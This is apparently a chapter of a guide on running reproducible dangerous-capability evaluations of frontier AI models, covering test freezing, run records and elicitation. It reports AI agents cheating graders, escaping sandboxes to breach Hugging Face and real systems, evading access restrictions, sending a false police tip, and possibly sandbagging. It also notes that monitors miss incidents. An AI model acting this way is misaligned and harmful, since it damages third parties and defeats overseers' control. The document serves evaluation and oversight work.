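Google DeepMind still uses alert thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded in July that the frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A developer can still set a numerical threshold in its own test suite. Even a poorly supported threshold has some use if the team records its reasoning, because later evidence can then show which assumption was wrong.

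### What to freeze before the run

A *frozen specification* is a version of the suite's instructions that nobody may change during a run. For CY-4, it should fix all of the following:

- **Tasks.** The specification includes the exact wording, the files and the starting state of every practice system. If the team can drop a task once it has seen the results, it can drop the one that caused the alert.
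- **Scoring code.** This is the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Giving credit for partial solutions, for example, can raise a score without any change in the model.
- **Grader.** Some answers need a person or another AI model to mark them. The team fixes the marking instructions and, for an AI grader, the snapshot, because a stricter grader could make a new model look safer.
- **Attempt limits.** A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. The team has to decide in advance which figure counts.
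- **Elicitation budget.** This covers staff time, computing, tools and any extra training that testers may use.
- **Thresholds.** The specification gives the alert threshold for each test, and says what the team will do if a model reaches it.
- **Exclusion rules.** These say which runs the team may discard, such as those in which the test server crashed, and whether it repeats them.

Exclusion rules need particular care when the model refuses or cheats. A refusal should not count as inability, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version with reduced safety restrictions.

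Cheating is harder to classify. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. A model that fools the scorer has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, but discarding the run would hide the deception, which is more worrying. The team should report such runs separately and repeat the task with the loophole closed.

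Researchers in other fields call this kind of advance commitment *preregistration*. The Forum says it can prevent confirmation bias and stop evaluators from adjusting their criteria to suit the results. It also warns that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because teams often discover flaws in their experiments only while running them. This is a good reason to allow corrections, as long as teams disclose them. If a task in CY-4 turns out to be impossible, the team can correct it, give the suite a new version number and report the results with and without the change.

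Testers need a fixed elicitation budget to compare M-2.1 fairly with M-2.0, but real attackers will use whatever methods work best at the time. Anthropic once specified that testers should use 1 per cent of a model's compute on elicitation, then replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. A developer can avoid the conflict by reporting two scores, one that uses the fixed budget to show how the model has changed, and another that uses the best methods available and counts towards the alert threshold. The team can set a minimum effort for the second score in advance and still let testers try anything beyond it.

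### Why some tasks stay private

If a task appears on the public internet, it may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then repeat a solution without being able to find one. A developer that knows the tasks may also tune its model to them, perhaps without meaning to. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish. A realistic biological test with a full answer key, for example, might teach an attacker the steps it tests for.

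Developers therefore keep some tests private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes 23 private cyber challenges that Anthropic developed with the security firm Irregular. They were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Keeping the challenges private protected the measurement, but Anthropic ran them without a formal cyber threshold, so no score would have automatically led to action.

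If a test is private, outsiders cannot check whether it is too easy, too hard or broken. A developer can publish the format, the scoring method and a few retired tasks, and let a trusted reviewer inspect the rest. It should also keep the private tasks from the staff who train the model. Outside testers risk revealing their own tasks to the

 company, because the prompts they send to its servers may remain in its logs. They need an agreement that the company will not train on those prompts.

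### Two suites that cover many developers

A developer's own suite cannot show how its model compares with those of other companies. Two outside projects attempt this, with quite different designs.

The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and within days it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The firm writes the tests, keeps the items private, runs them on new releases and publishes the results. The chemical and biological benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets forbidden help from a model. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A persistent attacker would make many attempts, so these figures are more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating the chance that someone eventually succeeds.

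Gray Swan finds many of its attacks through public competitions. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Few developers could organise a search that large for each release.

Another benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences in rank mean little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

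Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, takes a broader approach with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia relied largely on existing benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score. The safety tests measured, for example, how often the model refused harmful requests. Concordia then used the two scores to calculate a "Risk Index". Over the year, the highest index of any model rose by 31 per cent for cyberattack and 50 per cent for loss of control.

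Existing benchmarks make it easier to cover many models, and other researchers can repeat much of the work. But public tasks are more likely to have appeared in models' training data, and top scores on some of these tests were already approaching the maximum. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year.

The combined index might also give a capable model with strong refusals the same rating as a weak model with none, although only the capable model is dangerous once someone gets past its refusals. The separate capability and safety scores are therefore more useful to a developer than the index.

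Neither project could replace CY-4 for the invented M-2.1. Gray Swan's four categories of catastrophic risk don't include cyberattack, and Concordia's general cyber benchmarks don't test the specific steps where the criminal group would get stuck. Gray Swan's jailbreak results could still inform the developer's safeguard tests. If an outside suite's results differed greatly from the developer's own, the developer would have reason to investigate both.

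### Anthropic's objection to fixed tests

Anthropic doubts that a company can specify the decisive tests in advance. In version 3.4 of its policy, which it still listed as current on 2 December 2026, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

This view comes from Anthropic's experience with prespecified evaluations, which it used under its first policy and abandoned in October 2024. It argued that such tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative for the actual danger. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve them in advance was impractical. The company now prefers to make a positive case for safety from all the available evidence. It also found that testing every three months led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough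 testing and better methods.

The objection is strongest for the threshold on automated AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably involve automation. No set of tasks could measure either directly. The company revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

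But a developer that chooses its evidence after seeing the model has a lot of freedom, and commercial pressure will tend to push it toward evidence that supports release. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment involves. Without some fixed tests, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a new model is safer or the company has changed its argument.

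A fixed core of tests can accompany open-ended testing. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction for outside reviewers, who may replicate a developer's tests to confirm its findings or use different methods to check its safety claims. The core tests can show change between releases and trigger closer assessment even if they aren't decisive, while experts remain free to investigate whatever looks dangerous in the new model.

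This answers much of Anthropic's objection for cyberattack and biology, where teams can test many of the limiting steps. It helps less with automated research, for which the core can provide only indirect evidence. Running the core also takes staff time, so it should be small and mostly automated.

The developer needs rules for cases where the two kinds of testing disagree. It should never dismiss a worrying finding from open-ended testing because the model scored low on the core tests. If experts decide that an alert from the core tests is false, they should explain why in writing before the release decision. When open-ended testing reveals a dangerous ability that the core tests missed, the team should add a task for it to the next version of the suite.

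## Identifying exactly which model and safeguards were tested

A frozen suite keeps the test the same, but the developer also has to record what it tested. A product name is a poor record because the model behind it can change. OpenAI sells access to "chat-latest", a name that points to a recent model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots behind that name in June, August and October 2026. Someone who ran a cyber suite on chat-latest in July and again in September would have tested two different models under one name.

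One set of weights can also be released under two names, as when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 with the same weights but different safeguards. To reuse or compare results, a developer has to record each part of the tested configuration separately.

### The parts that can change

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can alter results even when the weights stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes office tasks designed to provoke mistakes such as unauthorised payments and data leaks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome in 18.8 per cent of them. When OpenAI added instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0 per cent.

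Tools and scaffolding also affect test results, though sometimes only slightly. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 of 16 possible steps. It averaged 10.75 with scaffolding that prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from "low" to "max". Testers can't assume the highest level gives the highest score. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 did best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, and two days later corrected this to "high". Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses words. OpenAI doesn't let customers set the main ones, temperature and top-p, for Astra, so an outside tester can record only that OpenAI chose them.

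Between the user and the model, classifiers block some requests and routing determines which model answers. An account's access tier, which sets its permissions, can also change the safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with a flagged account might therefore record more refusals than other customers would get.

The software that serves a model can also change its test scores. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The model names stayed the same, but OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

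### Identifiers for each part

The best identifier for weights is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and hashes are designed so that finding two files with the same one is infeasible. The hash doesn't show how large a change was, so the developer should also record which snapshot the new one came from. Storing the weights less precisely to save computing also changes the hash, so the developer needs the hash of the version it serves.

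Outside testers rarely have the weights, so they have to rely on the name in their requests to identify the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* distinguishes fixed names from aliases, which the company can redirect. The alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format but always refers to one snapshot. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, short names such as "opus" point to the latest version unless the user sets a specific one.

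OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single snapshot of the model, gpt-6-astra, with no date in its name. A date would help outsiders notice an update, but even a fixed name identifies only part of the configuration. Anthropic warns that it can change the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model without changing its name or weights.

A commit in the version-control system Git identifies the exact state of the code, provided nobody has changed the files since. A container, the packaged software environment in which a test runs, has a digest, which is a hash of its contents. Teams should record the digest because a container's label can later refer to a different build. If someone rebuilt one of CY-4's practice machines with a newer, patched program, the break-in could become harder even if the written task stayed the same.

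A team can hash prompts like any other text. For a classifier, the record needs a hash of the weights and the cut-off score at which the classifier blocks a request, because moving the cut-off changes what gets through. The record should also identify the grader fixed in the suite's specification.

### What Inspect records automatically

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, publishes free evaluation software called Inspect. The program writes a log of every run, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields. They include:

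- the model name and generation settings
- the task version and the identifiers of the individual test items
- the Git commit, with a warning if the code had uncommitted changes
- the versions of installed software packages
- the type of sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model works
- the scorers and any other models involved, such as a grader
- settings that somebody changed during the run, with the time and the person's name

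The log's standard fields cover most of the test but much less of the model. None of them records a hash of the weights, the provider's classifier version or hidden instructions the provider adds. Inspect couldn't discover these details by sending requests to a company's servers. A developer testing its own model knows them and can enter them in the log's free-form metadata before the run, along with the container digests.

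By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors, to save storage, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The team should turn on full logging for a run that will inform a release decision. Inspect also saves many providers' identifiers for individual requests, so a provider that keeps good records could later look up which classifier was running.

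An old log is more useful if the team can still run the old test. Tasks in Inspect Evals, a companion collection of tests, have version numbers such as "3-A". UK AISI's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* shows how to find the commit that contains an earlier version and reinstall that version.

### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5 is available to the public, with classifiers that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and was released first to vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both and states which one each test used.

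The cyber results show why this label matters. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps, compared with 5.56 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 takes over after a flag, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 is about as capable as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.

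A developer needs both descriptions. The result for Mythos 5 should be compared with the capability threshold, because it shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the classifiers. The flagging rate is evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic's conclusion about Fable 5 is less certain than either number. The classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the stronger model may already have done useful work by the time Opus 4.8 took over. Running Fable 5 with the switch enabled, and publishing the score, would show whether that earlier work matters.

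Fable 5's safeguards also changed within days of release. At launch, a safeguard against use by competing AI developers altered some answers without notifying the user. Researchers objected that this could distort evaluations, and WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden changes with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to describe the new behaviour. Results from before and after the change come from different configurations, even though the product name and weights stayed the same.

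### When another model gives the answer

Outside testers of Fable 5 couldn't turn its classifiers off. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers who sent a flagged prompt through Anthropic's API got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or retry on Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over automatically. Claude Code logged the switch as a separate event, so a tester who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

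The scoring method made a large difference on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures the underlying model, because the first includes another model's answers and the second treats every blocked question as a wrong answer. On the company's overall index, the two methods gave 75.14 and 74.92 per cent, so someone checking only that index would hardly have noticed the problem.

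Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports separate pass rates for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone (22.8 per cent) and those where Opus 4.8 took over (17.6 per cent). Separate rates are more informative than a blended score, but the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone are not a random sample, because the classifiers had diverted science questions. To account for this, the paper compares other models on the same subset.

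Inspect's default settings can cause the same confusion. A refused task usually scores zero, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this looks identical to a genuine failure. The tester can have Inspect report a refusal as an error, but must also set it to continue after errors, or the first refusal will end the run. If the tester allows Opus 4.8 to answer instead, Inspect records both the model requested and the one that answered.

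Testers should check the name of the serving model on every turn, or turn the substitute model off, because refusal notices do not reveal every switch. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing", in which later turns of a conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. No model refused these turns, so they carry no marker of a switch, though the response still names the model that answered. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a hash of its earlier text and applies the routing across the customer's organisation, so a second attempt at the same task might start on Opus 4.8.

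The record should also show what caused each refusal. Anthropic gives the same stop reason whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined, and uses a separate category field to identify the classifier. The distinction matters for M-2.1 because someone who stole the weights would get the trained refusals but not the classifier.

### Later versions of earlier models

The previous model in a comparison also needs an identifier. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those published at launch. A reader who sees Astra outperform GPT-5.6 Sol therefore can't tell whether OpenAI tested Sol as released in July or an updated version.

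To track danger, the developer of M-2.1 should compare it with the M-2.0 snapshot that had the last full evaluation, as it would when judging an update. The developer should label any result from a later version separately. Comparing Astra with the latest Sol instead helps customers decide whether to switch.

OpenAI says its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. With complete run records, a team that finds such a mistake can identify every other result that used the same settings.

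### Tests on an earlier training snapshot

Laboratory trials and expert red-teaming can take weeks, so developers often start them before the final snapshot exists. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version for the red-teaming, the uplift trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons. It had removed the safeguards that make this version refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did not directly compare this version with the final model, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

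The tested version had not received Mythos 5's later training, which may have made Mythos 5 more capable. Anthropic had also changed the tested version's tendency to refuse, which could have raised or lowered its scores. The helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

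The gap between the tested model and the final one matters more for some decisions than for others. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies the matching safeguards, so a somewhat higher score on the known-weapons tests would have changed little. The judgement on novel weapons was much closer. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts, partly because it was poor at recovering from critical errors. The automated tests for that threshold used the final model, but much of the human testing did not. If the last stage of training had made the model better at recovering from errors, those human tests would not have shown the improvement.

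*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state which model versions they tested, whether any was the deployed version, and which safeguards were on. If an evaluation didn't include the deployed version, the developer gets full credit only if it also estimates how the tested versions' capabilities differ from the deployed version's.

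The developer can make that estimate cheaply by running the automated tests on both snapshots with the same settings. If the final snapshot does no better, apart from chance variation, the slow results can carry over. The developer should rerun the slow tests, or a shortened version of them, if any of these is true:

- The final snapshot scores materially higher on a relevant automated test.
- The earlier result was close enough to a threshold that a small gain could change the decision.
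- The later training included material related to the threat.

The developer does not need to rerun a test if it has already assumed the model is over the threshold and applied the full safeguards for that threshold. But tests of refusals and propensities always need to be run on the final snapshot, because the last stage of training often targets those behaviours.

### A run record for M-2.1

The invented record below is for a capability test of M-2.1 on CY-4 with safeguards off. The tested weights come from a version trained to refuse less, so their hash differs from that of the snapshot the developer plans to release. The last column shows which earlier results become invalid for the new configuration if the part listed in that row changes.

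| Field | Invented entry | Results that a change makes invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Run | CY4-0112, capability test; start and end times; tester's name | None |
| Tested weights | Hash beginning 7c1e; reduced-refusal version of release candidate 3 | All results from the old weights |
| Snapshot for release | Hash beginning b240; automated comparison in run CY4-0113 | All |
| Serving software | Version 5.8, with weights at full precision | All, until a short rerun gives matching scores |
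| System prompt | Hash beginning 91fd | Safeguard and propensity; capability if the new prompt could help the model more |
| Tools and scaffolding | Command line and file editor; commit 4ae7, no uncommitted changes | Capability, unless the tested tools were at least as good; safeguard and propensity if the model can take new kinds of action |
| Effort and sampling | Maximum effort; temperature 1.0 | Capability if the new settings could raise the score; safeguard and propensity |
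| Attempt, turn and time limits | As fixed in the CY-4 specification | Capability if users will get more |
| Classifiers | Off | Safeguard |
| Routing | No substitute model; M-2.1 answered every turn | Safeguard; capability if another model could answer |
| Access tier | Internal testers | Safeguard, if the new tier has looser protections |
| Suite and test environment | CY-4 at commit d03b; container digest beginning 62aa | None, but old and new scores are not directly comparable |
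| Grader | Scoring code at commit d03b; AI grader hash beginning e519; marking instructions version 2 | None, unless the old grader was faulty; scores are not directly comparable |
| Results | Score, refusals, errors and serving model for each attempt; location of the full log | None |

Under the rule used in the last column, an old result no longer covers a configuration if the change could have made the result more worrying. This is hard to judge for classifier updates, because a new version that blocks more requests overall may still let through an attack that the old version caught. The table therefore treats safeguard results as invalid after any change to a classifier.

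When a result is invalid, the defaults for each type of change still determine how much the developer has to repeat, which isn't always a full run. The old record stays on file because it still accurately describes the configuration that the team tested.

The safeguard test needs its own record, which should give the hash of the release snapshot, the version and cut-off of each classifier, the routing rules and the customer's access tier. If the team can't find a value, it should write "unknown" and treat that field as changed when it next considers reusing the result. An outside tester usually won't know the classifier version, so the safeguard result is firm evidence only for the dates of the test.

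## Running the tests so that results can be repeated

A complete run record lets a second team set up the same test, but it doesn't make the original run a good one. If a practice server was down, or the model ran out of time, a second team could follow the record exactly and repeat the mistake. The developer therefore needs a fixed procedure as well as a fixed suite. For the invented model M-2.1 and its cyber suite CY-4, the steps could be:

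1. Run a small pilot on the previous model, M-2.0, and compare the scores with its old ones.
2. Check that nothing can leave the test environment and that every task has a solution.
3. Run the capability tests on M-2.1 with safeguards removed or reduced.
4. Run the safeguard tests on the configuration planned for release.
5. Review the transcripts.
6. Repeat the jobs that failed for technical reasons.
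7. Ask someone who did not run the tests to sign off the results.

### Before the main run

The pilot uses the old model, M-2.0, because the team knows roughly how it should score. If M-2.0 does much worse on the same tasks than before, the software or the grading has probably changed. Piloting on M-2.0 also keeps staff from seeing early scores for M-2.1 and adjusting the test to suit them. Since the pilot comes before the full environment check, it should use only easy tasks and allow no outside connection except to the model.

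For the environment check, the developer can borrow from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which lists what the company asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asks them to run the tests by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

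Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. One way is to write a reference solution, a script that completes the task, and run it in the same environment. If the script fails, the team has found a broken task before it can lower a model's score.

Finally, the prompt should list which systems the model may attack. Anthropic recommends an instruction ("You should not access the internet") over a description ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left a connection open, the description is false, and the model may start to doubt whether anything else it encounters is real.

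### Why capability and safeguard tests need different configurations

A team can't test a model's capabilities and its safeguards in the same configuration. A safeguard test counts blocked requests, but in a capability test a block prevents the team from learning what the model would have done next. When UK AISI tested protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards as well as "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports cyber scores from Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, rather than from the default product.

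Safeguard tests may need more than one configuration too. OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluations on the model directly, without the classifiers that protect the product. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results help show what might happen if a classifier failed, but they don't show how often an attack on the whole product would succeed. To measure that, the developer of M-2.1 has to repeat the attacks with every safeguard switched on.

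It is harder to choose the setting for a propensity test. In July 2026, during internal cyber tests, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model would compromise the infrastructure around it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. Testing without that software and prompt would greatly exaggerate the danger to ChatGPT users, but it would be right for research inside the company, where models may run without them. The developer should therefore test the model in each setting where it plans to use it.

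Another option is to leave the safeguards running but stop them from intervening, as OpenAI did in a later test of whether Astra would attack infrastructure outside its task. The team sees what the model does when nothing stops it and can check afterwards which actions the safeguards flagged, but doesn't learn how the model would respond to being blocked.

### Fixing the elicitation budget

When two runs of the same suite on the same snapshot give different results, elicitation is the most likely cause. The team should fix four parts of the budget:

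- *Tokens.* These are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a limit on them caps how long it can work. Models use them at different rates. On a set of 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra got its own code to run much more often than Sol while using far fewer output tokens. A tight limit would hold Sol back more than Astra, so the team should report scores at two or three limits.
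- *Attempts.* The number must be the same for both models, and the attempts must be independent. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that should have worked alone shared discoveries and pooled computing power, which gave some of them much more help than any budget for a single attempt would allow.
- *Tools.* Both models should have the same tools and scaffolding, in the versions listed in the run record.
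- *Engineer time.* Staff may spend weeks improving the prompts for a new model and give its predecessor an old one. The team should set the same number of hours for each model and start both from the same plain prompt.

A single prompt can make a large difference to test results. On OpenAI's office tasks, telling Sol when to ask for approval more than halved its rate of unintended outcomes. OpenAI ran the same comparison on four models. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

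| Model | Unintended outcomes without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Someone who tested Sol without the instructions and Astra with them would report a sixfold improvement, but when both models are given the instructions, Astra's rate is a little over a third of Sol's. The instructions can also change how the models rank. Luna did slightly worse than Sol without them and slightly better with them, although a difference that small may be chance.

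These tasks measure behaviour, and a model's ability may depend less on the setup. For instance, the scaffolding that prompted Mythos 5 to keep going on ExploitBench barely raised its score. The effect of the setup varies so much that a developer has to measure it on its own test suite.

When better tools appear between releases, the developer can keep the comparison fair by rerunning the old model with the new tools. Suppose an older model solved 30 per cent of a suite with last year's tools and a newer one solves 50 per cent with this year's. If the older model solves 45 per cent with the new tools, only 5 of the 20 points gained come from the newer model.

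The extra run also shows that the older model is more dangerous than its last assessment suggested. If that model is still in service, its risk estimate needs revising. If time allows, testers should also run the newer model with the old tools, because a tool may help one model more than another.

### Faults that change the score

Most of the common testing faults make a model look less capable than it is, so a careless run is more likely to understate the model's risk than to overstate it.

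| Fault | Effect on a capability score | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted as inability | Too low | Short transcripts that end in a refusal, mostly on tasks that look dangerous | Repeat with a version trained to refuse less |
| Broken environment | Usually too low | Every model stops at the same point, and the reference solution fails | Repair the task and repeat it for both models |
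| Token or time limit | Too low | Many attempts end exactly at the limit while the model is still making progress | Raise the limit for both models and report both sets of scores |
| Changed automated grader | Too high or too low | Old transcripts get different marks | Use one grader for both models' transcripts |
| Cheating | Too high | The answer appears without the work needed to find it | Close the loophole, repeat the task and report the cheating |

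Even a large developer can publish results from a badly configured test. OpenAI released Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's HealthBench scores 19 days later. HealthBench grades answers to medical questions rather than testing for catastrophic risk, but a cyber or biology suite could also be badly configured.

After the correction, Astra scored 64.7 on the version for clinicians and Sol scored 60.5. On the main version, they scored 58.3 and 57.0. With gaps of that size, a setup error that shifts scores by a few points could hide an improvement or create a false one. OpenAI attributed the error to a "misconfiguration" in its correction notice but didn't describe it or repeat the old scores, so a reader can't tell from the notice how large the error was.

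A 19-day delay would be more serious for M-2.1, because by then the developer might have released it based on the wrong score. The pilot on M-2.0 could reveal such a fault in time if the fault affected both models.

HealthBench results also depend on the scoring rule. Longer answers tend to earn more marks, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the main version, Astra scored below Terra before the adjustment (56.9 to 58.7) and above it afterwards (58.3 to 57.0). A developer that introduced such a rule between releases could report progress where the old rule would have shown a decline. It should keep the transcripts so that it can mark both models' answers again under the same rule.

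Impossible tasks can lead to cheating. ExploitGym, the suite OpenAI was running during the Hugging Face incident, has 898 tasks in which a model must break into software to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had set up without permission.

Most of the agents had already got the right text by cheating. Many kept working for days because they had learned that the published grader also checked how a model found the answer. OpenAI's own grader did not check this. Anyone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the cheated answers for genuine successes.

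### Transcripts, reruns and sign-off

A person can't read every transcript from a large run, so teams use AI models to search them, but these searches can miss serious incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cyber tests and found three serious incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents as severe as the first four.

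The team running CY-4 should begin with a list of every job and check that each has a transcript. People can then read all the successes on the hardest tasks, samples from tasks where every attempt failed, and a random selection of the rest. The random selection matters because an AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. When Anthropic tested some of its monitors on the most serious incident, they failed to flag it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Reviewers should look at what the model did before they read its explanation.

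Anthropic found that some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. A reviewer who dismisses a warning during a test run should give a written reason.

The team should repeat a job only for a reason that the exclusion rules allow, and the person who decides should not know whether the attempt succeeded. Otherwise, staff may find technical excuses to repeat jobs whose results they dislike. Dropping crashed jobs is also risky. If long attempts crash the server more often, the remaining results will come mostly from easier tasks and the score will be too high.

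The reviewer who signs off confirms that the results are valid but does not judge whether the model is safe to release. The sign-off should list any faults that remain. If the reviewer won't sign, the developer should treat the result as missing, not as a low score.

### When the tests cause harm

Cyber capability tests are hazardous partly because they remove safeguards that might stop the model from going too far. OpenAI's incident happened during such tests. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other and get online. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although no person had told them to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR, reported that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

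OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the cyber tests resumed after staff rebuilt the affected service. OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' reasoning, were not running on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

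OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a move to offline environments for training and evaluation. The company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries.

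Anthropic's four serious incidents had a simpler cause. The outside partner that built the tests had left them connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it tightened isolation and monitoring.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, which the company considers much less severe. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It had also worked around data access restrictions and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Stan's news report *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), one model had sent a false tip about a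 murder to Philadelphia police. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

Working offline also makes the tests easier to repeat, because a real website can change between the run on M-2.0 and the run on M-2.1. But it makes the tests less realistic, especially for agents that customers will use on the open web. The developer can build copies of websites, but this takes work and the copies may not behave like the originals.

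The team can test M-2.1 without its usual safeguards if it puts other protections in place. Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can leave the model free to attack the practice target, so the team can still measure the model's ability. The team should mark any task that ended this way as stopped in the run record, because the model might still have solved it by permitted means.

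### Reading a low score

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. For both reasons, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. If M-2.1 breaks into a practice system without cheating, the team knows it has the ability to do so, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed under those conditions.

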